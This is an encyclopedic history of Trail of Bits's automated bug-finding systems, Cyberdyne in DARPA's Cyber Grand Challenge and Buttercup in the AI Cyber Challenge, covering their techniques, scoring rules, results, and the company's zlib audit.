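# Trail of Bits in DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge and AI Cyber Challenge

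## The 2015 qualifying event: many bugs found, no place in the final

Trail of Bits is an American security research company that audits software and builds tools for finding flaws in it. The company entered both contests that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has held for machines that find and repair software flaws without human help. For the Cyber Grand Challenge (CGC), which ran from 2014 to 2016, DARPA commissioned small, deliberately flawed programs and gave entrants only the compiled versions. The AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, used the source code of real open-source projects. Trail of Bits's first system, Cyberdyne, did not qualify for the CGC final, but one of the finalists, Deep Red, used an improved version of it there to find bugs. Trail of Bits's second system, Buttercup, took second place in the AI Cyber Challenge.

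DARPA announced the CGC in October 2013. At the time, repairing a software flaw depended on experts at every step, and DARPA (2014) described their analysis as an artisan process that often took weeks or months for a single problem. DARPA modeled the contest on capture the flag, a game in which security experts attack and defend flawed programs, and arranged to hold the 2016 final alongside DEF CON, the Las Vegas hacker conference with the longest-running game of that kind. The winner would receive $2 million.

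Teams could enter at their own expense or apply to DARPA for funding. Trail of Bits announced that its proposal was one of seven accepted for funding. The other six came from ForAllSecure, GrammaTech, Lekkertech, SIFT, SRI and the University of California, Berkeley. DARPA expected to pay $750,000 for each of two twelve-month phases, and funding for the second phase depended on reaching the final.

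### How a machine looks for flaws

DARPA called the entrants' machines cyber reasoning systems (CRSs). A CRS finds flaws in a program it has never seen, proves that they exist and produces a repaired version, all without human involvement. Each proof, which DARPA called a proof of vulnerability (PoV), is an input that triggers the flaw.

The flaws in the CGC were memory-handling errors. Suppose a program sets aside 64 bytes for a user's name and then copies in whatever the user sends. A 100-byte name overwrites whatever the program kept in the neighbouring memory. This often crashes the program, and a carefully chosen input may let an attacker take control of it.

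The flawed programs, called challenge binaries, ran on DECREE, a stripped-down operating system that DARPA built on top of Linux for the contest. DECREE has no files or threads, and its programs can do little more than receive data, send data and request memory. DARPA also made sure that the programs followed no existing network protocol, so teams could not prepare their machines with knowledge of how web servers communicate with browsers, for example. The machines had to work out each program's behaviour themselves.

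Most teams relied on two techniques. One is fuzzing, which means running a program on very many altered inputs to see which ones make it fail. Fuzzing is fast, but it gets stuck on conditions that a random input almost never meets. *Driller* (Stephens, Grosen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a toy program that asks for a number and prints a winning message only if the number is above 10 and its square is 152,399,025. The answer is 12,345, and a fuzzer drawing 32-bit numbers at random would need about four billion guesses on average to find it.

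Symbolic execution gets past such a check by treating the input as an unknown. The tool follows a path through the program, collects the conditions along the way (here, that *x* exceeds 10 and that *x* squared equals 152,399,025) and passes them to a solver, which returns 12,345. Every branch that depends on the input can double the number of paths, so twenty such branches in a row can produce about a million. One remedy is to fuzz until progress stops and then use the solver to get past the obstacle. *Driller* tried this on 126 of the qualifying event's programs and found as many vulnerabilities as the event's top-scoring team did in the same time. Cyberdyne also combined the two techniques, passing inputs back and forth between a fuzzer and two symbolic execution engines.

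Most inputs don't crash the program, so a bug-finding system needs another measure of progress. The usual one is code coverage, which is how much of the program a set of inputs causes to run. An input that reaches new code is worth keeping and altering.

Repairing a program is difficult for a different reason, because inserting an instruction into machine code shifts everything after it and can leave jumps pointing to the wrong place. One way around this is lifting, or translating the machine code back into the intermediate language that a compiler uses between source code and executable. A tool can then insert new instructions in that form, and the compiler can lay out the program again.

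### The rules of 3 June 2015

DARPA held the qualifying event on 3 June 2015. According to DARPA (2015), 104 teams had registered the year before and 28 took part. Their machines received 131 challenge binaries, each with at least one intentional flaw, and had 24 hours to send back repaired versions and proofs of vulnerability (PoVs). Human players in a typical capture-the-flag event get about ten programs and 48 hours. The top seven teams would go on to the final.

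DARPA scored each program separately and added up the results. Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, an account by the designers of the scoring, give the formula:

Score = Availability × Security × Evaluation

The evaluation factor was 2 if the team's PoV crashed the original program and 1 if it did not. A proven flaw therefore doubled the score for that program.

The security factor measured how well the patch stopped attacks. DARPA ran its own PoVs against the patched program, and if the patch stopped none of them, the factor was zero. Otherwise it was 1 + ½ × (Reference + Consensus), where Reference is the share of DARPA's PoVs that the patch stopped, and Consensus is 1 if the patch also stopped every PoV from the competing teams and 0 if any got through. The organisers limited the weight of competitors' PoVs because they feared that a team might raise its score by registering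 sham rivals to submit attacks it already knew how to stop.

Availability, between 0 and 1, measured how well the repaired program still did its job. DARPA ran a set of functional tests and compared the program's processor time, memory use and file size with a reference. It then took the lower of two marks, one for functionality and one for performance. The performance mark depended only on the largest overhead, with file size counted at a quarter. An overhead of up to 10% carried no penalty. At 100%, when the repaired program used twice the resources of the original, availability fell to zero, and so did the whole score for that program. Between those points, the mark fell faster than linearly.

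A perfect patch with a working PoV earned 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 points, and a perfect patch alone earned 2. A team that crashed a program but returned it unpatched got 1 × 0 × 2 = 0. Price and colleagues explain that they wanted to leave room for teams that only defended, but keep teams that could only attack out of the final. Because the three factors were multiplied, a team could also find a flaw, prove it and stop every attack on it, yet earn almost nothing if the repaired program ran slowly.

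### Patching by translation

The main source for what Trail of Bits did that day is its own post-mortem, *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015). According to the post-mortem, Cyberdyne patched a program by rebuilding all of it. The system first used McSema, a translator that later became a public tool, to translate the challenge binary into LLVM bitcode, the intermediate language of the open-source LLVM compiler toolkit. It then inserted checks so that the program would test whether a memory read or write was legitimate before carrying it out. LLVM's standard optimisation routines tidied up the result, and the system converted the bitcode back into an executable.

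When one of these checks failed, the program exited in an orderly way. In the example of the 64-byte name, the program would still receive the over-long name but would exit before writing the 65th byte. The programmer's mistake remained in the code, but the checks were enough for the contest, because a PoV in the qualifying event had to cause the kind of crash that memory corruption produces, and an orderly exit did not count. DARPA had also told entrants that it set no requirements on how they secured a program.

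Working in bitcode let the company track every memory allocation. LLVM also let it run complicated analyses, such as following data through a program or detecting loops, with almost no extra work. The company expected the method to work on ordinary software too, since nothing in it was specific to DECREE.

The engineers built two strategies for deciding which memory accesses to check. Generic patching began with every access and excluded those that the system could prove safe. Bug-based patching began with the single access where Cyberdyne had found a bug and added nearby accesses that looked risky. Each strategy had several sets of rules of thumb that balanced security and speed differently, and the company tested the resulting patches against one another.

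Cyberdyne used only generic patching in the qualifier. Bug-based patches ran slightly faster, but only generic patching could protect programs in which Cyberdyne had found no bugs. That mattered a great deal under DARPA's formula, because a program with no successful patch scored zero, while a good patch could earn 2 points even without a PoV. The results support this reasoning, at least on coverage. Cyberdyne found flaws in 65 programs and successfully patched 94, including at least 29 in which it had found no flaws.

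Price and colleagues write that the organisers wanted machines to correct particular flaws rather than mask them with general-purpose protection, and that they designed the penalties for memory and processor use partly to push teams that way. Trail of Bits had chosen the kind of patch those penalties were meant to discourage, but that choice does not fully explain the team's result.

 Bug-based patches went through the same translation into bitcode and back, and by the company's own account they were only slightly faster.

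### A score of 21.36

Of the 94 patched programs, 56 kept all their functions, 30 kept some and 8 no longer worked. Trail of Bits suspected errors in McSema's translation wherever a program had lost functions. Among the top ten teams, the company ranked itself second for the number of bugs found, fourth for the security of its patches and fifth for the number of fully working ones. It came last of the ten for the performance of its patched programs. Its total of 21.36 points put it ninth, two places short of the final.

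The scores support the company's view that performance was to blame. Every patch that counted as successful had a security factor above 1, so the 56 fully working programs alone would have earned more than 56 points with full marks for performance. Instead, all 94 programs together earned 21.36 points, or about 0.23 each, so availability must have averaged less than 0.23.

In the official measurements, the patched programs had a median processor overhead of 76% and a median memory overhead of 28%, and only the larger figure counted. A score falling in a straight line from 1 at 10% overhead to 0 at 100% would be 0.27 at 76%, and DARPA's curve gave less than that. A program with the median overhead could therefore have earned about one point at most, even with a flawless patch and a working PoV.

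The company had expected to do far better. Based on Cyberdyne's own performance measurements, its total score was 106, which would have meant second place. Those measurements showed little processor overhead and too much memory use, so the engineers reworked the patcher to use less memory and more processor time. By DARPA's measure, processor overhead was the larger of the two, and the change increased it.

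Trail of Bits illustrated the mismatch by comparing the official medians with overheads of 33% for processor time and 69% for memory from its own tests. The comparison is not direct, because the company's figures describe the worst of its patching methods. Only the larger overhead counted, so a program at 69% would have scored almost as badly as one at 76%. That small difference cannot explain a fivefold gap between the expected and actual totals. The estimate of 106 was presumably based on a method with lower overheads, but the company did not publish those figures. Its tests did find more overhead in memory than in processor time, whereas the official medians showed the reverse.

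DARPA had offered a way to discover this in time through two practice events, held in December 2014 and April 2015 and scored with the official tools. For the first, it allowed several submissions per program and planned to publish a list of digital fingerprints of the submitted files with their scores, so that each team could look up its own. A team with a working patcher could have tested different versions to see which scored best, but Trail of Bits did not have its patcher fully working until after the second event.

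Trail of Bits planned its computing power much more carefully. As a small company with scattered staff, it could not house many servers, so it rented machines from Amazon. DARPA had promised only "more than 100" programs, but the engineers prepared for a thousand, each with gigabytes of recorded network traffic. They also ran complete copies of the system, named Biggie, Tupac and Dre, in three Amazon regions in case a whole region failed. They used 297 machines on the day, though 17 would have been enough.

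### The company's account of its failure

The July 2015 post is unusually frank for a public post-mortem. Trail of Bits published its worst ranking along with its better ones, gave the figures that its planning had gotten wrong, and wrote "we chose poorly" about its decision on where to focus. The post's central diagnosis is also consistent with the scoring formula.

Trail of Bits' explanation for its faulty measurements is fair but incomplete. The company wrote that the organisers kept the official performance tools secret so that nobody could game them. Price and colleagues largely concede this. They had never stated plainly that they would count the processor cycles a program used in its own code, outside the operating system, and had left teams to infer the measure from the practice events. They write that this "caused some competitors to model the performance metrics incorrectly".

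Still, DARPA had published the main terms of the formula in March 2014, including the 10% allowance and the rule that only the greatest increase would count. DARPA's *Scoring a Challenge Binary Set*, an undated guide for competitors, explains how they could approximate the measurements themselves by adding up processor time over all the tests, averaging the growth in peak memory and in memory-page requests, and comparing file sizes. It warns that the official measurements were more precise. Precision mattered because the programs were so small that one extra page of memory or a brief delay could be a large percentage increase.

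The company also said that the slowness was not a fundamental problem and that it would have fixed it had it known. The qualifier did not test these claims, though they may be true. The post attributes the slow programs partly to the translation into bitcode and back, which the whole patcher depended on.

The text of the company's post ranks it second for bugs found, but the descriptions attached to two of the charts put it ninth, both for bugs found and for the security of its patches. The company placed ninth overall, so whoever wrote the descriptions may have carried that number over. Goodman and Dinaburg (2018) repeat the claim of second place in *The Past, Present, and Future of Cyberdyne*, but both worked for Trail of Bits, so the paper is not independent confirmation. DARPA's announcement of the finalists does not rank teams by bugs found, so second place is best treated as the company's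 own figure. LegitBS, the group that then ran DEF CON's capture-the-flag game, reported that the 28 teams together found flaws in more than 99 of the 131 programs.

Trail of Bits wrote in the post that finding flaws in 65 programs and rewriting 94 "proves, without a doubt," that one can "automate the actions of a talented software auditor". The results don't support so strong a claim. Cyberdyne found flaws in just under half of the programs, though it could assume that all of them were flawed, and no human auditor examined the same programs for comparison. The contest covered memory errors that can be detected by a crash. An auditor also looks for mistakes that don't cause crashes, such as a missing permission check, and has to judge which findings matter to the client.

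Goodman and Dinaburg defend the contest's realism by pointing out that the challenge programs behaved in complex ways and contained vulnerabilities their developers had not known about. That is a good reason to take the 65 seriously as an achievement in automated bug-finding in unfamiliar compiled code, though the company claimed a broader one.

Three of the seven funded teams reached the final: ForAllSecure, Berkeley's CodeJitsu, and TECHx, a team from GrammaTech and the University of Virginia. Trail of Bits could still reach the final by joining a finalist, because DARPA allowed teams to combine after the qualifier. At the end of its post, it sought a finalist that wanted its technology, and said that without one it would adapt the system to find and patch flaws in real software.

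## Cyberdyne's bug-finding engine and the tools and audits that followed, 2015–2018

As Trail of Bits had planned, Deep Red used Cyberdyne in the 2016 final, and Trail of Bits applied it to ordinary Linux software. The bug-finding engine, which Goodman and Dinaburg described in detail in 2018, was the part that mattered in both cases.

### Breeding inputs

Goodman and Dinaburg describe Cyberdyne as a genetic algorithm. The inputs are the genes, and an input's fitness is the code coverage it adds. Cyberdyne produced inputs that reached further and further into the program, and some of them crashed it.

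Each computer in the cluster ran four services, which exchanged inputs through a shared database. A fuzzer called GRR altered existing inputs, and a symbolic executor called PySymEmu calculated new ones. The mixer spliced inputs together, and the minset kept the smallest set of inputs that covered all the code reached so far.

The paper illustrates the mixer with a program that asks for a player's name and then presents a maze. A player who solves the maze reaches a high-score screen, where an overly long name triggers a bug. Suppose Cyberdyne starts with a short name and a few wrong moves. GRR alters this input many times, and one variant has a very long name. PySymEmu treats the moves as unknowns and works out a sequence that solves the maze. If both inputs reach new code, the minset keeps them. The mixer can then combine the long name with the winning moves to produce an input that crashes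 the program.

Real crashes also came from inputs that several tools had helped produce. In *New Perspectives on Automated Vulnerability Discovery*, Dinaburg traced one crash back to an input from KLEE, an open-source symbolic executor that early versions of Cyberdyne used. PySymEmu built on that input, and GRR altered the result into one that crashed the program.

### A million runs an hour

GRR is an emulator that translates a program's 32-bit instructions into 64-bit ones as the program runs, and adds instructions that record coverage. Working in 64 bits gave it eight extra processor registers, so it could do its own bookkeeping without disturbing the program's registers.

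Translation takes time, and existing translators, such as Intel's PIN, repeated the work on every run. That matters little for a program that runs for hours, but a fuzzer runs the same short program billions of times, so GRR saved its translations to disk and reused them. It labelled each translation with a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the program's executable memory. If the program rewrote its own code, the hash changed and GRR translated that code again.

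GRR also saved time by using snapshots. Most programs do the same setup before they read any input, so GRR ran that setup once, saved the program's state and started every later run from there. It also kept all input and output in memory. In the contest, one GRR process typically altered and ran a million inputs an hour.

PySymEmu used the same snapshots to deal with the explosion of paths that limits symbolic execution. It could load a program's state from deep inside a run and start treating data as unknown only at that point. It also produced an input at every fork, without waiting for the path to end, which gave GRR a steady supply of inputs. It chose which path to follow more crudely, using a ranking formula the engineers had found by trial and error. As a hedge, it sometimes picked at random from the five best and five worst paths.

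The third important choice was how precisely to record coverage. For each branch, Cyberdyne recorded the addresses of the previous branch, the current branch and the destination. It turned these three numbers into a position in a file and set the bit there. In a small file, different branches often share a bit, so the system treats some new code as already covered and discards inputs it should have kept.

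This helped at the start because a smaller minset gave each input more processor time, and simple alterations were enough to expose shallow bugs. In the company's experiments, Cyberdyne could find most of these bugs in the first 30 minutes only when its recording was very imprecise. Harder-to-reach bugs required a larger file and a better way of assigning positions in it.

KLEE did not remain part of Cyberdyne. It works on LLVM bitcode, which normally comes from source code, so in the contest Cyberdyne had to produce the bitcode with McSema, the translator its patcher also used. Goodman and Dinaburg write that KLEE was hard to understand and maintain, and that it did not separate its own memory and code from the tested program's. As a result, it reported false crashes and missed some real ones.

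Trail of Bits acknowledged in a 2019 post, *Binary symbolic execution with KLEE-Native*, that McSema sometimes translated programs inaccurately and could not always recover the order in which their instructions run. KLEE-Native, an intern's modified version of KLEE, avoided using McSema by starting from a snapshot, as GRR did, and translating the code as it ran.

According to Trail of Bits' *A fuzzer and a symbolic executor walk into a cloud*, GRR and PySymEmu together found more bugs in the qualifying event than a competing system that used the fuzzer AFL and the analysis platform angr. This compares whole entries, including their computing power (10,692 processor cores for Trail of Bits, according to Dinaburg's slides), so it doesn't show which tools were better on equal terms.

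### Fourth place with Deep Red

Deep Red was a small team of Raytheon engineers, according to the final's brochure, *World's First All-Machine Hacking Tournament*. Goodman and Dinaburg write that a faster and more accurate version of Cyberdyne was a key part of the team's bug-finding. The team's complete system was called Rubeus.

DARPA (2016) announced the three prize-winners and listed Rubeus among the other four finalists. In *the only winning move*, fuzyll (2016) extracted the full results from DARPA's raw data. Rubeus came fourth with 251,759 points, 2,693 short of third place and its $750,000 prize.

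For several early rounds, Rubeus scored about as well as Mayhem, the eventual winner. According to TechBeacon's *DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge recap*, Rubeus fell back because its patching hurt the performance of the software it was trying to protect. Its scores collapsed in rounds 26 to 29, when it earned 4,786 points, while fuzyll estimates that a machine that did nothing would have earned 11,100. With the difference added to its total, Rubeus would have finished third.

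By the same estimate, the idle machine would have scored 258,500 over the whole final and beaten every team except the top two. fuzyll warns that this score may be too high, because an attack that failed against patched rivals might have succeeded against an unpatched machine. The totals are also a poor measure of Cyberdyne, because they combine bug-finding with patching and running speed, and Goodman and Dinaburg credit their system only with the bug-finding.

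### What the company released

Trail of Bits released McSema as open source in 2014, before the qualifying event, and lists the announcement on its *Publications* page. The company kept working on it after the contest. Its *McSema* (2017) reports that translated programs ran faster and used much less memory than before. Slow speed and high memory use had ruined the company's score in 2015. *Heavy lifting with McSema 2.0* (2018) shows the next version translating a program built for 64-bit ARM processors. RevGen, a translator from outside the company, has used McSema's format for describing a program's structure.

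GRR followed in November 2016. Trail of Bits' *Shin GRR* (2016) invited outside contributions, but the public version was of limited use. It ran only contest programs, in their original form or rebuilt for Linux, and it lacked the scheduler that had selected what it fuzzed. The *GRR* repository lists four contributors.

McSema and GRR are no longer maintained. *lifting bits*, the GitHub page for this family of tools, marks both as archived, and ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, dates the last change to GRR to September 2019. Remill, a related library that also translates machine code into bitcode, is still open for development. The company's current catalogue, *Open Source*, lists Remill among its tools for analysing compiled programs but omits McSema and GRR.

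In April 2017 Trail of Bits released Manticore, a symbolic executor that had grown out of PySymEmu. Manticore generates inputs that make a program behave in different ways, and users can write Python scripts to check, for example, whether any input reaches a given line. According to Trail of Bits' *Manticore* (2017), the company was using the tool to build a program analyser for another DARPA project, and people who tried it before release had used it to solve reverse-engineering puzzles, including one from a Google contest, and to generate an exploit.

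Manticore later gained support for smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) and for WebAssembly, a format for running compiled code in web browsers. It attracted much more interest than GRR, with about 3,800 GitHub stars to GRR's 241. In 2022 Trail of Bits released a second symbolic executor, which its *Maat* (2022) describes as a lower-level tool built for speed.

Trail of Bits no longer develops Manticore. According to the *Manticore* page in its catalogue, the company will review small fixes from outsiders but leaves support to the community. The repository is not archived, though, and ecosyste.ms records a change in August 2025.

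### One benchmark for every tool

On 1 August 2016, three days before the final, Trail of Bits released cb-multios, a port of DARPA's challenge binaries to Linux, macOS and Windows. Two interns did most of the work, which was largely replacing DECREE's seven system calls with equivalents on each operating system. The collection grew to 241 programs.

Trail of Bits' *Your tool works better than mine?* argues that the challenge binaries could show which bug-finding tools work best. Developers had been testing their tools on short snippets of flawed code, which were too simple, or on real applications, whose bugs were not all known. The binaries were whole programs, such as games and image processors, with known flaws and an input to trigger each one. They also came with patches and functional tests, so researchers could measure how much a defence impaired a program. The post cites machine learning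 and solvers for logical formulas as fields that advanced quickly once researchers agreed on standard benchmarks.

Part of that argument depends on knowing every bug in the programs. The post expressed "very high confidence" that all of them had been found. Within days, according to TechBeacon, Xandra, the runner-up in the final, found a bug that the challenge designers had not known about. Such bugs may make the programs more realistic, as Goodman and Dinaburg argue, but a benchmark gives a tool no credit for finding an unlisted bug, or even counts the finding as a false alarm.

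Another doubt, raised on the security mailing list Dailydave in September 2016, was whether the set allowed a fair comparison between different kinds of fuzzers. Stortz (2016), who had helped with the port, disagreed in *The difference between block-based fuzzing and AFL*, calling the set "a perfect shooting gallery" and arguing that 241 programs offered plenty of fair comparisons. Stortz also acknowledged that all of the programs are network services, often with simplified protocols, and that DECREE has no files. A good result on the set is therefore weaker evidence about software that reads documents or images from disk.

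The port was also incomplete. Its documentation calls it a work in progress, and the programs that do not yet build are in a separate directory.

### Moving Linux software to DECREE

Cyberdyne could only test programs written for DECREE. To test a Linux library, the engineers ported it to DECREE, which they expected to be quicker than adapting Cyberdyne to Linux. They compiled the library and everything it depended on into a single file of LLVM bitcode, removed unused code, and supplied simple substitutes for features DECREE lacked, such as files and clocks.

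They tried this at the end of 2015 on libotr, a library for encrypted messaging. Trail of Bits' *Hacking for Charity* (2016) says the port took about two weeks and writing an application to exercise the library took longer. Cyberdyne then ran on 48 processors for 24 hours and found no memory errors. The company called this "a very good sign" but warned that it had tested only part of the library and bugs might remain.

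Five weeks after the post appeared, the German security firm X41 D-Sec found a serious memory error in libotr by reading the code. Its *Advisory X41-2016-001* (2016) explains that an attacker could send a message whose stated length was the largest number that 32 bits can hold. The library added one, the total wrapped around to zero, and the program set aside no memory before copying in four gigabytes of data. The attack required a message of more than 5.5 gigabytes and worked only on 64-bit systems. DECREE programs are 32-bit, so Cyberdyne could not have triggered the error.

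### The zlib audit

In August 2016 Mozilla hired Trail of Bits to audit zlib, a compression library used in a huge range of software. As far as Trail of Bits knew, no one had paid for an automated security audit before. Mozilla paid 20% of the usual price for such work, according to Trail of Bits' *Automated Code Audit's First Customer* (2016).

Goodman and Dinaburg acknowledge that people had to port the library and write harnesses, the small programs that feed inputs to the code under test, before the automation could begin. A program that reads a file may need only one simple harness, but a library needs many, and whoever writes them has to understand how people use the library.

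*Zlib Automated Security Assessment* (Dinaburg and Cuoq, 2016) reports that the team wrote four harnesses, for the functions *compress*, *uncompress*, *gzread* and *gzwrite*. Cyberdyne tested each of these functions in zlib 1.2.8 for two weeks on a 48-core machine. The harnesses used the default compression strategy and fixed buffer sizes, with 4,096 bytes of input for the functions that compress data. The auditors left out functions they thought applications rarely used or that were unlikely to receive data from an attacker.

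Cyberdyne found no memory-safety flaws, and the report concludes that the assessed code was "highly unlikely to harbor these types of bugs". The tests ran 98.3% of the lines in inftrees.c, which had contained vulnerabilities before, and 75.3% of those in inflate.c, the main decompression code. They ran only 44.0% of deflate.c, the main compression code, and none of infback.c, an alternative decompressor.

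Dinaburg and Cuoq argue that the 44.0% is misleading because much of deflate.c runs only when a program chooses unusual settings. They also say the results compare "very favorably" with zlib's own handwritten tests. That is true of the compression code, which the handwritten tests barely covered. But the handwritten tests covered more of the decompression code, including 98.6% of inflate.c and every line of inftrees.c and infback.c.

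The audit produced five findings, none directly from Cyberdyne. TrustInSoft, a French company that makes code-verification software, checked zlib for violations of the C language standard that might cause trouble with future compilers. Its analyser runs code tens of thousands of times more slowly than normal, so it needed a small set of inputs that reached as much of the library as possible. Cyberdyne supplied many of them. TrustInSoft's *Auditing zlib* (2016) credits zlib's co-author Mark Adler with fixing four of the five problems. The fifth remained because no available solution was fast and compatible enough for the project.

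In December 2016 cve-assign (2016), in *CVE Request*, gave four CVE numbers, the standard identifiers for publicly known vulnerabilities, to the zlib audit's own findings. Goodman and Dinaburg were therefore wrong, strictly speaking, when they wrote in 2018 that no one had reported a vulnerability in the tested version. OSV's *CVE-2016-9841* (2017) rates one of the findings 9.8 out of 10, although the auditors rated it low. The low rating seems more sensible because the code calculated an address outside the permitted range but never used it to read or write memory, and the vulnerability record gives the possible impact only as "unspecified".

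Two later discoveries are a better test of the audit's conclusion, because both involve memory corruption and both affected version 1.2.8.

The first, CVE-2018-25032, is in *deflate*, the function that *compress* calls. Red Hat's *CVE-2018-25032* page dates the flaw to the introduction of the Z_FIXED option and lists versions 1.2.2.2 to 1.2.11 as affected. Certain inputs with many distant repetitions make zlib overwrite its own data. Ormandy (2022), in *zlib memory corruption on deflate (i.e. compress)*, was at first unsure whether the default strategy could trigger the flaw, then reproduced it reliably with Z_FIXED. The audit had tested only the default strategy, with inputs too short for any repetition to be more than 4,096 bytes away.

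The second, CVE-2022-37434, is in *inflate*, the core decompression function, and affects every version up to 1.2.12. An oversized field in a file's header can make zlib write past the memory set aside for that field. According to NVD's *CVE-2022-37434 Detail* page, only programs that call another function, *inflateGetHeader*, are at risk. The auditors wrote no harness for that function.

So the audit's conclusion is correct if "the assessed code" means four functions with particular settings, but not if it means zlib's compression and decompression code, as a Mozilla engineer might reasonably have read it. Each flaw was in a function that Cyberdyne had run for weeks, but exposing it required an option or a call that someone would have had to add to a harness.

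The company's publicity went further than the audit report. The company announced that its system had audited more code than a human could, in less time, in greater detail and at a lower cost, and that together with TrustInSoft's software it had found more vulnerabilities. The price is good evidence for the claim about cost. There was no human audit of the same version to test the other claims against, and according to the report, human review helped find the five problems.

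A manual audit of a newer version of zlib did follow nearly a decade later. Six auditors from the security firm 7ASecurity spent 32 working days on it, compared with five days of staff time in 2016, and reported ten issues (Aranguren, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026, *Pentest Report*). One was a possible buffer overrun in infback.c, the file that Cyberdyne had never reached. The most serious was a memory overflow in *gzprintf*, which the 2016 audit had not tested. The 7ASecurity auditors believe its cause dates back to a flaw first reported in 2003. The overflow occurs only when someone builds zlib without a standard function for limiting the length of text, and Simon (2026) asked on the oss-security mailing list whether anyone knew of a real system built that way.

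## Designing Buttercup for the AI Cyber Challenge, 2023–2025

Before Cyberdyne could test zlib, people had to port the library and write harnesses for it. In the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), which opened for registration in December 2023, DARPA's organisers supplied the harnesses. They took real open-source projects, such as the web server nginx and the database SQLite, inserted flaws and gave each team's machine the source code. As in the CGC, the machines had to work without human help, but they could now use large language models (LLMs), which can read and write code.

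Because entrants had the source code, they also didn't need the translation that had slowed Cyberdyne's patched programs. Their systems could change a few lines and rebuild the program with the project's usual compiler.

### Four objections to the draft rules

Trail of Bits announced in *DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (2023) that it would compete, citing its experience in the CGC. A month later, in *Our thoughts on AIxCC's competition format* (2024), the company called the draft rules much more realistic than the CGC but asked for four changes.

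Trail of Bits worried mainly about memorisation. DARPA appeared to be planning to put publicly known vulnerabilities back into recent versions of the projects, and commercial LLMs had almost certainly trained on descriptions of them. A system could then score well from memory and fail on unfamiliar flaws. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed study of the contest, reports that the organisers wrote most of the final's flaws by hand to avoid this, using old ones only as inspiration. Organisers and members of three rival teams helped write the study, so it is independent of Trail of Bits but not of the contest.

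New flaws solved only part of the problem, because the code around them was still familiar to the models. Michael Brown, who led the Buttercup team, said on OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026) that the models had already seen these projects in training, which made patching somewhat easier.

Trail of Bits also asked DARPA to keep at least 65% of the projects secret, so that teams could not tune their tools to them. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) required every project in the final to stay secret until the round began.

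The third concern was that DARPA might reject a valid PoV because the team had classified the error differently from the organisers. For example, a team might call an error an out-of-bounds write when the organisers had classified it more broadly as a buffer error. In the final, teams did not have to classify the errors they found, and any crash that DARPA could reproduce through a harness counted.

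Trail of Bits asked DARPA to give slow patches lower scores. The company had missed the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge final because its own patched programs ran slowly. It argued that teams could otherwise earn points for patches that nobody would use. DARPA left performance out of the score and considered only an unscored commendation for efficient patches.

### What the company took from Cyberdyne

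In March 2024, DARPA awarded Trail of Bits and six other small businesses $1 million each to build their entries. Trail of Bits (2024) explained the principles behind its entry's design when it announced the award.

Buttercup would take one idea directly from Cyberdyne, which had spread its work over many independent computers so that a failure on one did not stop the others. Some of Buttercup's computers would also specialise in particular programming languages.

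The company also wanted to use AI only where conventional tools did badly. It cited VulChecker, a machine-learning tool that one of its researchers had helped build. VulChecker beat a commercial analyser at finding integer overflows, in which a number grows too large for the space reserved for it. It had no advantage at finding simple buffer overflows, which fixed rules catch more efficiently.

Trail of Bits was especially cautious about LLMs. It had tested them for the UK government's Frontier AI Taskforce and found that they could match experts at tasks such as writing phishing emails but were about as good as novices at finding vulnerabilities in source code. It therefore planned not to use LLMs for work that needed a lot of reasoning, including finding new vulnerabilities. Brown said in 2026 that he had once expected the contest to rely too heavily on AI and "fall on its face", but that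 the models had patched far more flaws than he expected.

### The semifinal

Nineteen engineers built the first version of Buttercup in three months, according to Trail of Bits (2024). In each semifinal challenge, a competing system received a project with a history of up to 100 changes, any of which might have introduced a flaw. The system had four hours and an LLM budget of $100. Theori's *Winning the AIxCC Qualification Round* adds that it also had three computers of moderate power.

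Buttercup finished in the top seven at DEF CON in August 2024, which earned Trail of Bits $2 million and a place in the final. Trail of Bits (2024) reports a field of 39 teams, while Zhang and colleagues count 42 entrants.

The public leaderboard showed only which team had been first to find or patch each flaw. Buttercup was first to find three and first to patch six. A patch counted only if the same team had also proved that the flaw existed, so Buttercup was first to patch at least three flaws that another team had found first. All the teams together patched only 15 of the 59 flaws the organisers had planted, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. Buttercup's six first patches were a promising result for its patcher, though Trail of Bits acknowledged that it did not know the full scores.

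### A rebuild and three rehearsals

For the final, the engineers rewrote Buttercup almost from scratch but kept the overall design. Trail of Bits' slide presentation *Buckle Up, Buttercup* (2025) gives three reasons: they needed more complex analysis, a system they could scale up or down for each round, and better recovery from errors. They had also learned from the semifinal to test Java programs more thoroughly.

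DARPA had changed the task too. As Trail of Bits explained in *Kicking off AIxCC’s Finals with Buttercup* (2025), teams now ran their own cloud servers, could train their own models and had at least eight hours per challenge. In challenges called delta scans, a single set of changes introduced or exposed the flaws, while in full scans the flaws could be anywhere in the project. DARPA also sent SARIF reports, which are warnings in a standard format from tools that inspect code without running it. Some of these warnings were false, and the teams' systems had to identify them.

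DARPA held three unscored exhibition rounds before the scored round opened on 26 June 2025. Trail of Bits had gained little from the CGC's practice events because its patcher was not ready in time. This time its system, Buttercup, was working for the first exhibition round in April 2025 and, by the company's own account, did better than any other entry. Buttercup found and patched a flaw in each of the two challenges and spent about $1,000 of a $30,000 budget.

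In the second round, in May, a problem with the length of a filename crashed the part of Buttercup that looks for vulnerabilities. The engineers had designed Buttercup to contain local failures, but the whole system stopped after three of 18 challenges. They later reran the round and reported success on all 18. In the third round, in June, Buttercup found or patched flaws in 20 of 26 challenges. Without the rehearsal in May, the same fault might have appeared in the scored round.

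### Why the scoring favoured careful patches

Machines could earn points in the final with four kinds of submission:

| Submission | What it had to do | Points |
|---|---|---|
| PoV | Crash the program through a harness | 1 to 2 |
| Patch | Stop every known PoV for a flaw and preserve the program's functions | 3 to 6 |
| SARIF assessment | Judge correctly whether a warning was valid | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle | Link the PoV, patch or SARIF report belonging to one flaw | −7 to 7 |

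PoVs, patches and assessments lost value steadily, falling to half at the deadline. A correct bundle added half the combined value of its PoV and patch, plus up to three points for including the right SARIF report. Teams lost points for an incorrect bundle. The table gives the range reported by Zhang and colleagues, but DARPA's formula includes no SARIF component for a faulty bundle, which would make the worst case −4.

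DARPA added up the points for each challenge and multiplied the total by a factor for accuracy:

Accuracy multiplier = 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴

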